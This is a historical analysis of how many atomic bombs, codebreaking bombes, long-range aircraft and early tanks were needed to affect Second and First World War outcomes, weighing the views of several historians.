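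Anami's figure probably came from Marcus McDilda, an American fighter pilot whom Japanese forces shot down over Osaka and captured on 8 August. The military police tortured him to find out how many atomic bombs the United States had, but he knew nothing about them. When an officer threatened to kill him, he said that there were 100 and that the next would fall on Tokyo and Kyoto, the only Japanese cities he could name. *Lieutenant Marcus McDilda Unsung Hero of World War II*, a post on an aviation forum, says Anami repeated this story to the cabinet. The post is a weak source and wrongly calls McDilda a B-29 pilot, but the number and the mention of Tokyo match Hasegawa's account of what Anami said.

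Hasegawa finds no sign that the prospect of a hundred more atomic bombs changed anyone's position, and Anami himself went on arguing for a last battle. The army planned to kill so many invaders on the beaches that the United States would offer better terms, and the loss of more cities did not obviously undermine that plan. After the surrender, the army's Bureau of Military Affairs explained that it had expected the bomb to be extremely difficult to use on a battlefield, where the two sides would be close together and the units scattered. It had not foreseen the attacks behind the beaches that Hull was discussing on 13 August.

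Suzuki Kantaro, the prime minister, drew the opposite conclusion. In December 1945 he told American interrogators that Japan's leaders had expected a landing until the atomic bomb came, and then believed that the United States would no longer attempt one. Without a landing, Japan's army would have no invasion force to inflict losses on. If Suzuki's account is right, the expected number of bombs mattered a great deal, because a country with only two or three would still have had to invade.

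The second bomb also ended any hope that the Americans had only one, Wellerstein writes. It may even have led Japan to overestimate American production, since anyone who extrapolated from the three-day gap between the bombings would have expected ten bombs a month, about three times the real rate. The record of 9 August gives little support to the historian Robert Maddox's claim that Nagasaki was necessary because hardliners could otherwise have explained Hiroshima away. Hasegawa recounts that Japan's leaders heard about Nagasaki in the middle of a heated meeting and went on with the same argument.

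Japan also had few large cities left to bomb, as Ward Wilson, a writer on nuclear weapons, noted in a comment under Wellerstein's post. After Nagasaki, only nine Japanese cities of more than 100,000 people had escaped bombing. Three of those were on the northern island of Hokkaido, beyond the range of bombers from Tinian, and Stimson had ruled out Kyoto, which left five. Wilson doubts that Japan's government would have surrendered to save five cities after 68 had already burned.

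His count shows that the United States would soon have run short of undamaged cities for a long series of atomic bombs, but it leaves out Tokyo. Spaatz wanted to drop the third bomb there, although much of the city was already in ruins, because he cared more about its effect on the officials than about further destruction. The United States had to change the minds of only the emperor and a few ministers and officers, nearly all of them in Tokyo. Their small number helps to explain how two bombs could have had an effect out of proportion to the damage.

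### From Hiroshima to the emperor's broadcast

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China had issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. The Japanese government put off answering because it hoped the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would help negotiate better terms. Any change of course needed a unanimous cabinet and, in practice, the agreement of the Supreme War Council, whose six members included Anami, Toyoda and Suzuki. Burr and Hasegawa give the following sequence of events.

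| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 6 August | The first atomic bomb explodes over Hiroshima at 8:15 a.m. |
| 7 August | The cabinet meets, and the army asks to wait for an investigation. Togo Shigenori, the foreign minister, cables Moscow for an urgent answer about mediation. |
| 8 August | The emperor tells Togo that the war should end as soon as possible. A physicist sent to Hiroshima confirms that the bomb was atomic. The Soviet Union declares war. |
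| 9 August | Soviet forces invade Manchuria. The Supreme War Council meets in the morning, and hears about Nagasaki during the discussion. It cannot agree on terms, and the leaders meet again before the emperor late that night. |
| 10 August | The emperor decides for peace, and Japan offers to surrender if he keeps his powers. Truman halts the atomic bombing. |
| 12 August | The heads of the army and navy staffs urge the emperor to reject the American reply, which would place him under an Allied commander. |
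| 13 August | The cabinet again fails to agree. |
| 14 August | The emperor tells the leaders to accept, and Japan surrenders. Army officers try to seize the palace that night and fail. |
| 15 August | Japanese radio broadcasts the emperor's announcement. |

The Soviet attack came less than three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and a few hours before the bombing of Nagasaki. Historians who want to separate the effects of the bombs from those of the Soviet attack therefore have less than three days in which to study the effect of the first bomb by itself.

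### What made Japan surrender

The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank, whose arguments Hasegawa describes and disputes, give the bombs more weight than the Soviet attack. Their best evidence comes from the three days before that attack. On 8 August the emperor told Togo that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. Kido Koichi, the emperor's closest adviser, later recalled hearing much the same a day earlier.

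Asada also argues that the bomb came as a complete surprise and struck the homeland, while the army had half expected the Soviet attack, which fell on distant Manchuria. Frank calls the Soviet entry significant but not decisive. He points out that the army had already written off Manchuria and that the emperor made up his mind before accurate reports of the fighting there reached Tokyo.

Wellerstein summarises Asada as arguing that the bomb also let the army save face, because it could admit defeat by a revolutionary weapon more easily than defeat by an ordinary enemy. Yonai Mitsumasa, the navy minister, said something similar on 12 August, when he called the bombs and the Soviet entry "in a way a godsend". He explained that Japan could now stop the war without admitting how much its leaders feared unrest at home.

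Hasegawa thinks that the Soviet entry mattered more. His strongest evidence is Foreign Minister Togo's cable of 7 August, sent right after the cabinet had discussed Hiroshima, which shows that Togo still hoped to end the war through Moscow. The Soviet declaration of war destroyed that hope and gave the leaders a new reason to hurry, since they feared that a communist power would abolish the monarchy. On 13 August Suzuki refused Anami's request for a delay, saying that if Japan missed the chance that day, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea.

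Several officers supported this view when American interrogators asked them after the war. Toyoda said the Soviet entry did more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. Frank discounts such testimony because it came years later. Hasegawa replies that the officers had nothing to gain by stressing the Soviet attack, especially to Americans who would have liked to hear the opposite. But Kawabe, whose diary shows more alarm at the Soviet attack than at Hiroshima, told the interrogators he could not say which had been more decisive.

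Each side also relies on some weak evidence. Kido wanted posterity to believe that the emperor had bravely ended the war, so his memory of the emperor's words is suspect. Hasegawa stresses that the Supreme War Council did not meet until the Soviet Union had attacked. But Hasegawa himself writes that Suzuki ordered a meeting on the evening of 8 August, after the report from Hiroshima, and that Suzuki's secretary had finished the arrangements by about two in the morning. The news from Moscow came an hour or two later. The council would probably have met on 9 August even without the Soviet attack, although nobody knows what it would have decided.

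The cable of 7 August fits both views better than either side acknowledges. Togo told his ambassador in Moscow that the situation was "becoming more and more pressing". The bomb seems to have made the government more anxious to end the war through Soviet mediation, which it was already seeking, and the Soviet attack then made that impossible.

Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, argues from Japan's plans that the bomb did not decide the surrender. The government had two ways to avoid unconditional surrender, Soviet mediation or a bloody battle on the beaches. He argues that both could still have worked after Hiroshima, but neither was possible once the Soviet Union had invaded. He is surely right about mediation, but the army said in September 1945 that the Soviet entry had not directly affected its confidence in the battle for the homeland, though its defences in the north were very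 weak.

The political scientist Robert Pape (1996) doubts that civilian suffering did much to bring about Japan's surrender. In *Bombing to Win*, he argues that governments give in when they can no longer carry out their military strategy. By August 1945 the blockade had cut Japan off from the oil and raw materials its forces needed, an invasion was coming, and the Soviet attack showed the army's leaders that they could not hold the homeland. In his view, the fire raids and atomic bombs harmed civilians far more than they harmed Japan's strategy. This argument explains well why the burning of 60 cities had not brought surrender, but it explains less well why the emperor spoke of the new weapon on 8 August, before the Soviet attack.

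Without either shock, the fire raids would have continued, and so would the blockade, for which B-29s were laying mines in Japanese waters. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet entry or a planned invasion. Nobody can test that conclusion, and the Survey had reason to think well of bombing. If it was right, the bombs could still have decided when Japan surrendered, but they brought the surrender forward by at most eleven weeks, measured from 1 November, or twenty, measured from the end of the year.

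Hasegawa, by contrast, thinks that the Soviet entry alone might have brought a surrender before 1 November, but that the bombs alone would not have. He also thinks that Japan would have made the same decision without the bombing of Nagasaki. On his view, the soldiers whom the Soviet Union had gathered in the Far East did much to bring about the surrender. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* puts their number at 1.5 million. If Asada and Frank are right, one or two bombs changed the date of surrender, but if Hasegawa or Pape is right, the end of the Pacific war owed more to mass armies and fleets than is commonly thought.

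The evidence probably cannot settle how much each cause contributed. But even if the bombs mattered most, two were enough only because Japan had already lost its navy, its imports and most of its large cities, and its leaders were looking for a way out. In 1943 the United States might have needed many more. The number also depended on the surrender terms. Japan's first offer would have kept the emperor's powers, and the American reply left his future vague enough for the Japanese leaders who wanted peace to accept. If the United States had insisted on abolishing the throne, it might have needed more bombs or an invasion.

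### The same bomb against the Soviet Union

Within two weeks of Japan's formal surrender, American air force planners worked out how many atomic bombs they would need to cripple the Soviet Union, a much larger country. General Lauris Norstad sent their study, *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945), to Groves on 15 September. The planners assumed that the United States would have to destroy the centres of Soviet industry, transport and population at the start of a war, and they did not rely on frightening Soviet leaders into surrender.

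The method resembles the earlier formula for weapons that are destroyed in use. The planners listed 66 cities that together made 95% of Soviet aircraft, 97% of the tanks and 88% of the trucks. Most of the important industry was in 15 of them. The planners assumed that one bomb would destroy about four square miles, and that three well-placed bombs would put a modern city of any size out of action for some time. Ten of the 15 cities therefore needed three bombs each, four needed two and one needed a single bomb, for a total of 39. Obliterating all 66 cities would take 204 bombs, with as many as six for the largest.

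The planners then allowed ten bombs for enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere, and ten for places such as the Suez Canal whose destruction would cut off a battlefield. Finally, they allowed for failures, expecting that 35% of the bombers would be lost in the first attacks and that 75% of the bombs that got through would land close enough to their targets. Together these rates mean that just under 49% of the bombs would succeed, and the study used 48%.

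| | 15 cities | 66 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on cities | 39 | 204 |
| Bombs on enemy bases | 10 | 10 |
| Bombs to isolate battlefields | 10 | 10 |
| Total that must succeed | 59 | 224 |
| Total needed at 48% success | 123 | 466 |

At seven bombs a month, the rate Groves had promised for December, the smaller total would have taken about a year and a half to build, and the larger one five and a half years.

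Groves replied that the number was excessive. He wrote that the planners had underestimated the area each bomb would destroy by at least half, and that an attacker could end a city's usefulness without flattening all of it. Hiroshima no longer existed as a city, although many of its concrete frames were still standing. Groves gave no alternative total. If one successful bomb per city were enough, the same arithmetic would give about 73 bombs for the 15 cities and 179 for all 66.

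Even the lowest of these figures is more than 30 times the number dropped on Japan. The planners assumed the same bomb, but a different aim and opponent. The United States had used the bomb to push a nearly beaten Japanese government to surrender. At the start of a war with the Soviet Union, it would face undamaged air defences and, the planners feared, opponents who would use suicide tactics. It also had very little information about where Soviet industry was. The study did not estimate how many bombs a long war of attrition would need.

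The study also did not address whether the Soviet Union would surrender once its cities were destroyed. A committee of American officers took up that question in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), which examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. The committee was told to assume that every bomb would reach its target, so its estimate leaves out the losses that had doubled the requirement in 1945.

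Even with perfect delivery, the officers expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by only 30% to 40%, and not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. They did not think it would by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken the government's control. It would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their propaganda had told them about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, though it would slow later as fuel and equipment ran short.

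Harmon and colleagues still wanted the bombs used early. They knew of no other way to do serious damage quickly, and they thought the attack would save many Allied lives if armies followed it up at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the industrial estimate as valid, and added that the refineries and some other chosen targets would suffer more. They were less sure about the committee's conclusions on morale, which they called informed opinion about a question that nobody could firmly answer. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949, three months after the committee reported, and from then on an attacker also had to consider the risk of atomic retaliation.

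## Codebreaking machines, from one bombe to 211

Britain had one bombe, a machine for breaking the German Enigma cipher, in March 1940. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, Britain had built 211, and the United States had built more than a hundred others. The film *The Imitation Game* (2014) shows the mathematician Alan Turing breaking Enigma with a single machine.

A bombe helped the Allies read German radio messages but destroyed nothing itself, so its value depended on how Allied fleets and armies used the information.

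### Enigma and its daily settings

An Enigma machine looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps above the keys. When the operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three wired wheels called rotors. A reflector sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard by a different route, lighting the lamp of another letter. At least one rotor turned with every key press, so the same key could light a different lamp the next time. Someone with another Enigma in the same settings could type the scrambled letters and read the original message from the lamps.

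All the operators on a network took their settings, together called the key, from the same list, which usually changed every day. The army and air force chose three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. The navy chose from eight, which allowed 336. Three rotors with 26 positions each could start in 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 ways, and the plugboard allowed about 150 million million arrangements. *The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1945), from a US Army unit that ran bombes in England, notes that even if everyone in the British Isles had had an Enigma, each person would have had to try three million plugboard arrangements at every starting position of every rotor order.

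### How a bombe tested a guess

The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London, avoided most of that work by guessing part of a message's text, which they called a crib. German operators often sent stock phrases and formal addresses that could serve as cribs. Enigma could never turn a letter into itself, so the codebreakers could rule out many wrong places for a crib.

One example in the American report is a message to Hermann Göring. The scrambled text begins NLP, and the crib begins ANX ("An" is German for "to", and X marks a space). A codebreaker picks a rotor order and position, assumes that the plugboard joins A to B, and uses an Enigma with no plugboard connections to work out what that assumption implies.

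1. In the first position the rotors turn B into X. The message has N here, so the plugboard must join X to N.
2. In the second position N has become L. The plugboard turns N into X and the rotors turn X into Q, so it must join Q to L.
3. In the third position X has become P. The plugboard turns X into N and the rotors turn N into L, so it must join L to P.

But L already has a partner, Q, so the plugboard cannot join A to B at this rotor position. The codebreaker would then have to try A with C, and so on through the alphabet, before moving the rotors one step and starting again.

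A bombe automated this reasoning with electric current. It held copies of the rotors from 36 Enigmas, and its operators wired them together in the pattern of the crib. Current entered at one assumed plugboard pair and flowed to every pair implied by that assumption. At a wrong rotor position, it usually spread to all 26 possible partners of the test letter, which ruled them all out at once, and the rotors moved to the next position. If the current did not reach all 26, the machine stopped and the operator wrote down the position. Many stops were false, so other staff checked them and worked out the remaining settings by hand.

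Polish mathematicians had built an earlier machine, the bomba, which relied on the way German operators sent their starting positions. The Germans could change that procedure and did, so Turing based his machine on cribs instead. His colleague Gordon Welchman then added a board of wires that used the fact that if the plugboard joins A to E, it also joins E to A. According to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), the board cut the possible settings from thousands to a few.

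### One solution, many readers

Once the codebreakers had a network's settings for one day, they could read everything it had sent that day. Their targets were therefore the keys, not the individual messages. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (Smith, 2014) notes that British stations intercepted about 40,000 messages in November 1942, but the codebreakers did not need 40,000 separate solutions. *The History of Hut 6*, an official record of the group that worked on army and air force Enigma, lists 79 keys solved in one month of 1941, a year that ended with only 16 bombes. The American unit in England had ten machines and solved 425 keys in 15 months, almost one a day.

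The information was also easy to share. Any number of commanders could use the same decoded message, whereas a bomb can be dropped on only one city. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives an example from North Africa. (Ultra was the codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, and Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley before he became the official historian of British intelligence.) British forces used decoded messages about supply ships to choose which ones to attack, and the army on land learned from the messages how short of fuel its German opponents were.

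Sharing decoded messages still required secure channels and people who knew how to use them. Bletchley read a great many German messages during the Norwegian campaign of 1940, but Hinsley writes that commanders could make no practical use of them because the British lacked safe ways to pass them on.

Two groups also could not use the same bombe at once. The army and air force group competed for machine time with Hut 8, which worked on naval Enigma. Smith finds that Bletchley had no proper system for dividing that time until 1942.

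### Counting the machines

The first bombe started work on 14 March 1940. Smith dates its arrival to April in one passage and May in another, while Wilcox dates the first operational machines to August. The August date fits the second bombe, which was the first to have Welchman's board. The number of bombes then grew every year.

| End of year | British bombes in use | Jobs run that year |
|---|---|---|
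| 1940 | 2 | 273 |
| 1941 | 16 | 1,344 |
| 1942 | 49 | 4,655 |
| 1943 | 99 | 9,193 |
| 1944 | 192 | 15,303 |

Sources disagree slightly about these totals too. One wartime history that Smith cites implies 107 British machines at the end of 1943, not 99. *Bombe Types*, a guide by the team that rebuilt a bombe, advises some caution with all such counts because some machines went back to the factory for modification. Jackson's *Bombe Numbers* divides the final total as follows.

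| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Early three-rotor machines | 73 |
| Later three-rotor machines with faster relays | 69 |
| Four-rotor machines designed by Harold Keen | 57 |
| Four-rotor machines known as Cobra | 12 |
| Total | 211 |

The section that ran the bombes also counted 211 at the end of the war, but it seems to have listed one machine as a Keen design rather than a later three-rotor one.

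American figures vary more. The US Navy had 96 bombes in Washington by May 1944 and eventually built 121, close to Smith's figure of around 125. Jackson gives a total of 145 American machines without a breakdown, and that total may include some for the US Army. Britain and the United States together built roughly 330 to 360.

*WW2 and the Bombes* reports that the British Tabulating Machine Company, which made the British bombes, had to divert more than 70% of its capacity to them. Each machine had about a million soldered connections and ten miles of wire. The first ones took six weeks each to build, but in 1944 the number in use rose by almost two a week. By the end of the war, 1,676 women, nearly all from the Women's Royal Naval Service, and 263 men operated and maintained them.

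In December 1940 the company quoted £7,500 per machine. At that price, 211 machines would have cost about £1.6 million, or roughly $6 million, about one three-hundredth of the cost of the atomic bomb project. The comparison leaves out wages and buildings, and later models may have cost more, but codebreaking needed far less industry than the atomic bomb.

### How long one naval key took

Jackson calculates in *Bombe Speed* that a bombe needed at least 10.4 minutes to run through all 17,576 positions. According to Wilcox, changing the rotors between runs took another ten minutes, and setting up the wiring for a new crib took 35 to 50 minutes. With a short crib, a bombe could test three rotor orders in one run. A naval key with 336 possible orders therefore took 112 runs, and an army key with 60 orders took 20.

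For one machine and one naval crib, the time to test every order is

112 × (10.4 + 10) + 45 ≈ 2,330 minutes

or about 39 hours. More machines could share the runs, but each had to be wired first.

| Bombes working on one crib | Naval key (336 orders) | Army key (60 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 hours | 7½ hours |
| 10 | just under 5 hours | just under 1½ hours |
| 50 | 1¾ hours | just over 1 hour |
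| 112 | just over 1 hour | just over 1 hour |

So fifty machines are about 22 times as fast as one. Machines beyond the first 112 would not speed up work on a naval crib, but they could work on a different key.

These times are for a complete search. On average the right rotor order would turn up about halfway through, and codebreakers could rule out many orders in advance. But an actual run in early 1943 took about 16 minutes, which would raise the time for one machine to 49 hours, and many cribs were wrong. Over the whole war, about 20,400 of 36,000 jobs produced a solution, so each success took nearly two attempts on average.

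The table helps explain a request that Smith quotes from August 1940. Frank Birch, who ran the naval section, reported that Turing was certain he could break Enigma and keep it broken with ten machines. Ten machines could test a naval crib in an afternoon, leaving time for a second attempt the same day. A year later Bletchley still had only six, and the services had to share them.

### What late intelligence was worth

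Extra bombes mostly made codebreaking faster. One machine could usually have solved a naval key eventually, but by then the U-boats (German submarines) would have moved.

The desert war of 1942 shows how much speed could matter. Hinsley writes that Bletchley was reading German army messages at least a week late until midway through the battle of Gazala, which began in late May and ended in a heavy British defeat. From the first week of June, the average delay fell to 24 hours. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, believed that without Ultra the German general Erwin Rommel would have reached Cairo that summer. Bletchley had also solved new keys by then, so the extra bombes account for only part of the improvement.

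On the morning of 10 June 1944, decoded messages gave the location of the headquarters of the main German armoured force in Normandy, and Allied aircraft destroyed it later that day. The messages would have been almost worthless if they had been decoded a week later.

The best evidence that a few machines could be enough comes from the Atlantic in 1941. Bletchley began to read naval Enigma regularly in June, and the Admiralty used the messages to steer convoys around the waiting U-boats. Sinkings averaged 282,000 tons a month in the four months to June, then fell to an average of 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Hinsley reports an estimate that this saved about 350 ships. Bletchley had between six and 16 bombes then. But the codebreakers also had help from documents captured at sea, and according to a wartime history that Smith quotes, they had little hope of reading current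 naval messages without either captures or "a really large number of Bombes".

Bletchley was also short of staff. On 21 October 1941 Turing, Welchman and their colleagues Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to Winston Churchill, the prime minister. They said they were well supplied with bombes but could not get enough staff. The section that ran Bletchley's punched-card machines had stopped its night shifts, which delayed the naval keys by at least 12 hours every day, and they said about 20 more clerks would fix this. Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they wanted with extreme priority.

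Bletchley's total staff nearly doubled from 1,584 in March 1942 to 3,116 nine months later, and the number of bombes tripled during the year. Smith credits much of this growth to a change of management in February 1942, and thinks Bletchley generally expanded only when a crisis forced it to.

### The fourth rotor

In February 1942 the German navy gave its U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of positions by 26. The US Navy's *History of The Bombe Project* (1944) explains that Bletchley therefore needed either 26 times as many bombes or bombes that ran 26 times as fast. To match the speed of Turing's ten machines, Bletchley would have needed 260, more than Britain built during the war.

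Smith estimates that finding one day's U-boat settings could now take as much as 150 days of machine time. The calculation above gives about 41 days for 26 times the work. Smith's figure would fit a bombe that tested one rotor order at a time and took about 25 minutes on each. On either estimate, the dozen or so machines then running could not keep up with a key that changed every day or two, even if they did nothing else.

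British engineers tried to make the machines faster. The physicist Charles Wynn-Williams designed Cobra, a high-speed attachment for the existing bombe, while Keen designed a complete new machine. Bletchley first planned to build 34 Cobras and only six of Keen's machines, because Cobra was expected to be ready sooner. But the Cobra prototype failed in October 1942, the rival engineers quarrelled for months, and Britain eventually built 12 Cobras and 57 Keen machines. Keen's first model was expected to complete a four-rotor run in 22 minutes. An old bombe would have needed 26 runs of 10.4 minutes each, or four and a half hours, so the new one would be about 12 times as fast.

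The US Navy lost patience and started its own programme in September 1942. Its planners first wanted 336 units, one for each rotor order, which they counted as 112 machines because a British bombe could handle three orders at once. They then realised that analysis could rule out many orders. By March 1943 the British thought 90 four-rotor bombes would be enough even in bad conditions, and the Americans settled on 96.

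Bletchley got back into the U-boat messages in December 1942, before any of these machines was ready, using the old three-rotor bombes. Its codebreakers had books captured from a U-boat and had found that U-boat operators sent short weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position. This made the new Enigma behave like the old one and removed the factor of 26 for those messages. The German shortcut did more to make up for the lack of bombes than any British factory could have, but the Allies still needed faster machines in case the Germans stopped using it.

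Another German change came close to defeating even the large fleet of bombes. In 1944 the German air force began to use a reflector that its operators could rewire, and a captured list showed that they changed the wiring every ten days. According to the US Army report, a four-rotor bombe would take 16 days to find the wiring, and a group of coupled bombes would take three to four weeks. By then the wiring would have changed. An American machine designed for the task cut the time to about a day. The Germans also never switched all their networks to the new reflector. In the summer of 1944, Welchman warned that small improvements in the enemy's machines might still defeat Bletchley.

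### About ten Colossus machines

Colossus, an electronic machine designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, began work at Bletchley early in 1944. Britain had about ten by the end of the war. They attacked a different cipher, called Tunny at Bletchley, which the German high command used for teleprinter messages.

Ten Colossi were enough partly because fewer networks used Tunny than Enigma. Enigma carried the daily traffic of hundreds of units, while Tunny linked Berlin with the commanders of armies and army groups, so each Tunny solution could reveal plans and assessments that Enigma seldom carried. Colossus was also fast, reading punched paper tape at about 5,000 characters a second. According to the *General Report on Tunny*, an internal history from Bletchley's parent organisation, GC&CS, only 29 men joined its section as cryptographers, though many more people ran the machines.

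In March 1944 Bletchley broke the link between Berlin and Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west. Hinsley credits this break with much of what the Allies knew about German divisions in France before the invasion. But Bletchley had been reading another important link, to the German commander in Italy, since May 1943, before the first Colossus existed. The machines made this work much faster and more regular, but it did not depend entirely on them.

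### How much codebreaking shortened the war

Hinsley called the intelligence effort a "war-shortener" rather than a "war winner", according to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*. He thought the war would have lasted at least one year longer without it, and perhaps two.

He argued that Ultra did not win the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives without any, as far as he knew. With the United States in the war from December 1941, the Allies would have won anyway.

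Hinsley's case that codebreaking shortened the war depends on two campaigns. If Rommel had taken Egypt in 1942, he argues, the conquest of North Africa would have been delayed by at least a year, from May 1943 to the summer of 1944. If the U-boats had dominated the Atlantic in late 1941 and again in the winter of 1942–43, the Allies could not have built up enough men and supplies to invade France in 1944. By 1945 they would have faced finished coastal defences, new types of U-boat, jet aircraft and a full campaign of V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets) against Britain. Hinsley thinks the invasion might have had to wait until 1946.

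Other historians give codebreaking less weight. John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that knowing the enemy's plans does not decide a battle without enough force to use that knowledge. One of his examples is Crete, where in May 1941 the defenders had the German plan in advance and still lost. Hinsley adds that the warning led to very heavy German losses in that victory. He also concedes that at Alamein, in October 1942, Ultra mattered less than a British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

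Clay Blair, in *Hitler's U-Boat War*, questioned how close Germany came to winning in the Atlantic. He calculated that about 99% of the merchant ships in transatlantic convoys reached port. If so, the Allies could have absorbed more losses than Hinsley assumes. But some of those ships arrived because the Allies had used Ultra to route them away from U-boats, so we can't tell from this figure what would have happened without Ultra.

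Hinsley's own account of March 1943 is better evidence for the sceptics. By then Bletchley was reading U-boat messages again, but so many U-boats were at sea that convoys could no longer steer around them, and losses came close to a level that would have disrupted Britain's supplies. The Allies recovered with stronger escorts, better radar and aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean. Hinsley thinks Ultra made these forces far more effective, but information alone was not enough to protect the convoys during those weeks.

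The estimate of one to two years is also too broad to measure what the bombes did. It covers everything the Allies learned from important ciphers, including Tunny, those used for Japanese reports from Berlin, and the Italian shipping cipher, whose decrypts helped cause many of the sinkings in the Mediterranean.

The atomic bomb weakens the longer estimate further. Hinsley asks what the Allies would have done with it if Germany had still been fighting, and leaves the question open. A war in Europe that lasted into 1946 would have given the United States time to use the 20 or more bombs that Groves expected by the end of 1945, and nobody knows how many Germany could have withstood. Codebreaking probably shortened the war by some months, which is enough to make it decisive, but the second of Hinsley's two years is much harder to defend.

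## Small numbers at a bottleneck or before a countermeasure

A few units may achieve more before an opponent adopts a countermeasure than hundreds could achieve afterward. When the Germans added a fourth rotor to Enigma, for example, Bletchley was short of bombes almost immediately. A few units may also be enough when the opponent depends on a small number of exposed points, such as the bridges on an army's supply route.

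The total effect, E, is the number of units (N) times the effect of each unit per day (a) times the days until the opponent adapts (D):

E = N × a × D

Suppose an attacker must destroy 600 vehicles in 30 days, and each unit destroys two a day. Ten units are enough if the opponent never adapts. But if the opponent adopts a countermeasure after ten days that cuts each unit's effect by nine-tenths, ten units destroy 200 vehicles before the change and only 40 after it, so the attacker needs 25 units. If all 600 vehicles depend on 60 fuel trucks, though, three units can destroy the trucks in the first ten days.

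It is hard to predict how long an opponent will take to adapt. One who already has the countermeasure may need only days to start using it, while one who has to invent something may need months, or may fail.

### About 40 aircraft over the Atlantic

In 1942 German U-boats gathered in the "air gap", an area of the Atlantic south of Greenland, about 300 by 600 miles, that land-based aircraft could not reach. A U-boat chasing a convoy had to stay on the surface, because under water it ran on electric motors and was several knots slower. An aircraft that made it dive could save ships without sinking it. *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"* (Goette, 2005) reports that in early September 1942 a single aircraft made eight U-boats dive near one convoy, which lost no ships while the aircraft was there.

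The aircraft was a very-long-range version of an American bomber, the B-24 Liberator. Mechanics removed guns and other equipment and added fuel tanks. It could then fly 700 to 1,000 miles from its base and still spend a third of its time near a convoy. Britain had only eight or nine in service for most of 1942.

The physicist Patrick Blackett, who ran a research group for the Royal Navy, calculated the value of one Liberator aircraft in protecting convoys. He presented the calculation to a cabinet committee in February 1943, and MacKay (2023) retraces it in *Slide-Rule Strategy*. Convoys without air cover had lost 75 ships in 43 days, or 1.74 a day. Convoys with cover had lost 24 in 38 days, or 0.63 a day, so cover saved about 1.1 ships a day. Aircraft flew 147 sorties in those 38 days, or 3.9 a day, so saving each ship took about 3.5 sorties.

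A Liberator over the Atlantic lasted about 45 sorties, so it would save about 13 ships. It would also sink about one U-boat, since the 147 sorties had led to 43 attacks and about 8% of attacks succeeded. Blackett counted a sunk U-boat as three more ships saved, for a total of 16. The comparison is rough, because the days with cover may have differed from the others in weather or in the number of U-boats nearby. But the aircraft would look like a poor investment only if the estimate were several times too high.

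Philip Joubert, the head of the RAF's Coastal Command, said in November 1942 that 40 of these aircraft would close the gap. In January 1943, Allied planners thought it would take at least 80. In March, when shipping losses reached a crisis, only 20 were operational. By mid-May there were about 40, and Allied ships and aircraft destroyed 41 U-boats that month. Karl Dönitz, the German commander, withdrew his U-boats from the mid-Atlantic convoy routes. They came back four months later, in September, with homing torpedoes and heavier anti-aircraft guns, but lost again, and Dönitz gave up mass attacks there for good.

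Stronger escorts, codebreaking and, from March, small aircraft carriers also protected the convoys. Bell (2024), in *The Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap," and the Delay*, still considers the long-range aircraft essential to the victory. That seems right, because U-boats could always gather wherever aircraft could not reach. Forty aircraft were decisive because they covered the last such area on the main convoy route, after other forces had made the rest too dangerous for U-boats. They also came from mass production, which Goette says turned out 19,203 Liberators in all.

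Getting the 40 aircraft sooner would have mattered more than getting 80, because once aircraft covered the whole gap, another 40 would have had few sinkings left to prevent. Blackett's figure of 16 ships saved per aircraft would no longer have applied. Stephen Roskill, the official British naval historian, thought that meeting the navy's requests for aircraft in 1942 might have won the battle up to six months earlier, and Bell thinks he was probably close to the truth. Goette blames the delay mainly on leaders who preferred to bomb Germany. Bell replies that Coastal Command already had most of the aircraft needed, was using them over the Bay of Biscay, and only needed to modify them.

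### Tanks at Flers and Cambrai

The British army first used tanks on 15 September 1916 at Flers, during the Battle of the Somme. It assigned 49 to the attack, but only 32 reached the start line and 18 went into action, according to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*. *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“* (Fasse, 2007), a German history of early tank warfare, gives 36 at the start and reports estimates of nine to 27 in action. The attackers took two villages and advanced about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front, a useful local gain, but they did not break the German line.

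The Germans already had a countermeasure, since a shell from an ordinary field gun could destroy a tank. Fasse finds that German fire and close combat accounted for at least nine of the first tanks. On 5 October, less than three weeks after the attack, the high command ordered more than 45 light guns to the Somme for use against tanks. In January 1917 it ordered 50 special batteries of six guns each. It gave these orders without knowing what a tank looked like, and one sketch that staff officers circulated in October showed an armoured egg on wheels.

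Douglas Haig, the British commander, had overruled staff officers who wanted to wait until there were enough tanks for a mass attack. According to the History Learning Site, Winston Churchill, an early supporter of the tank, complained that the army had let his "land battleships" off too early. Some tank officers later agreed, saying the army had wasted the surprise on too few tanks with hastily trained crews, according to the National Army Museum.

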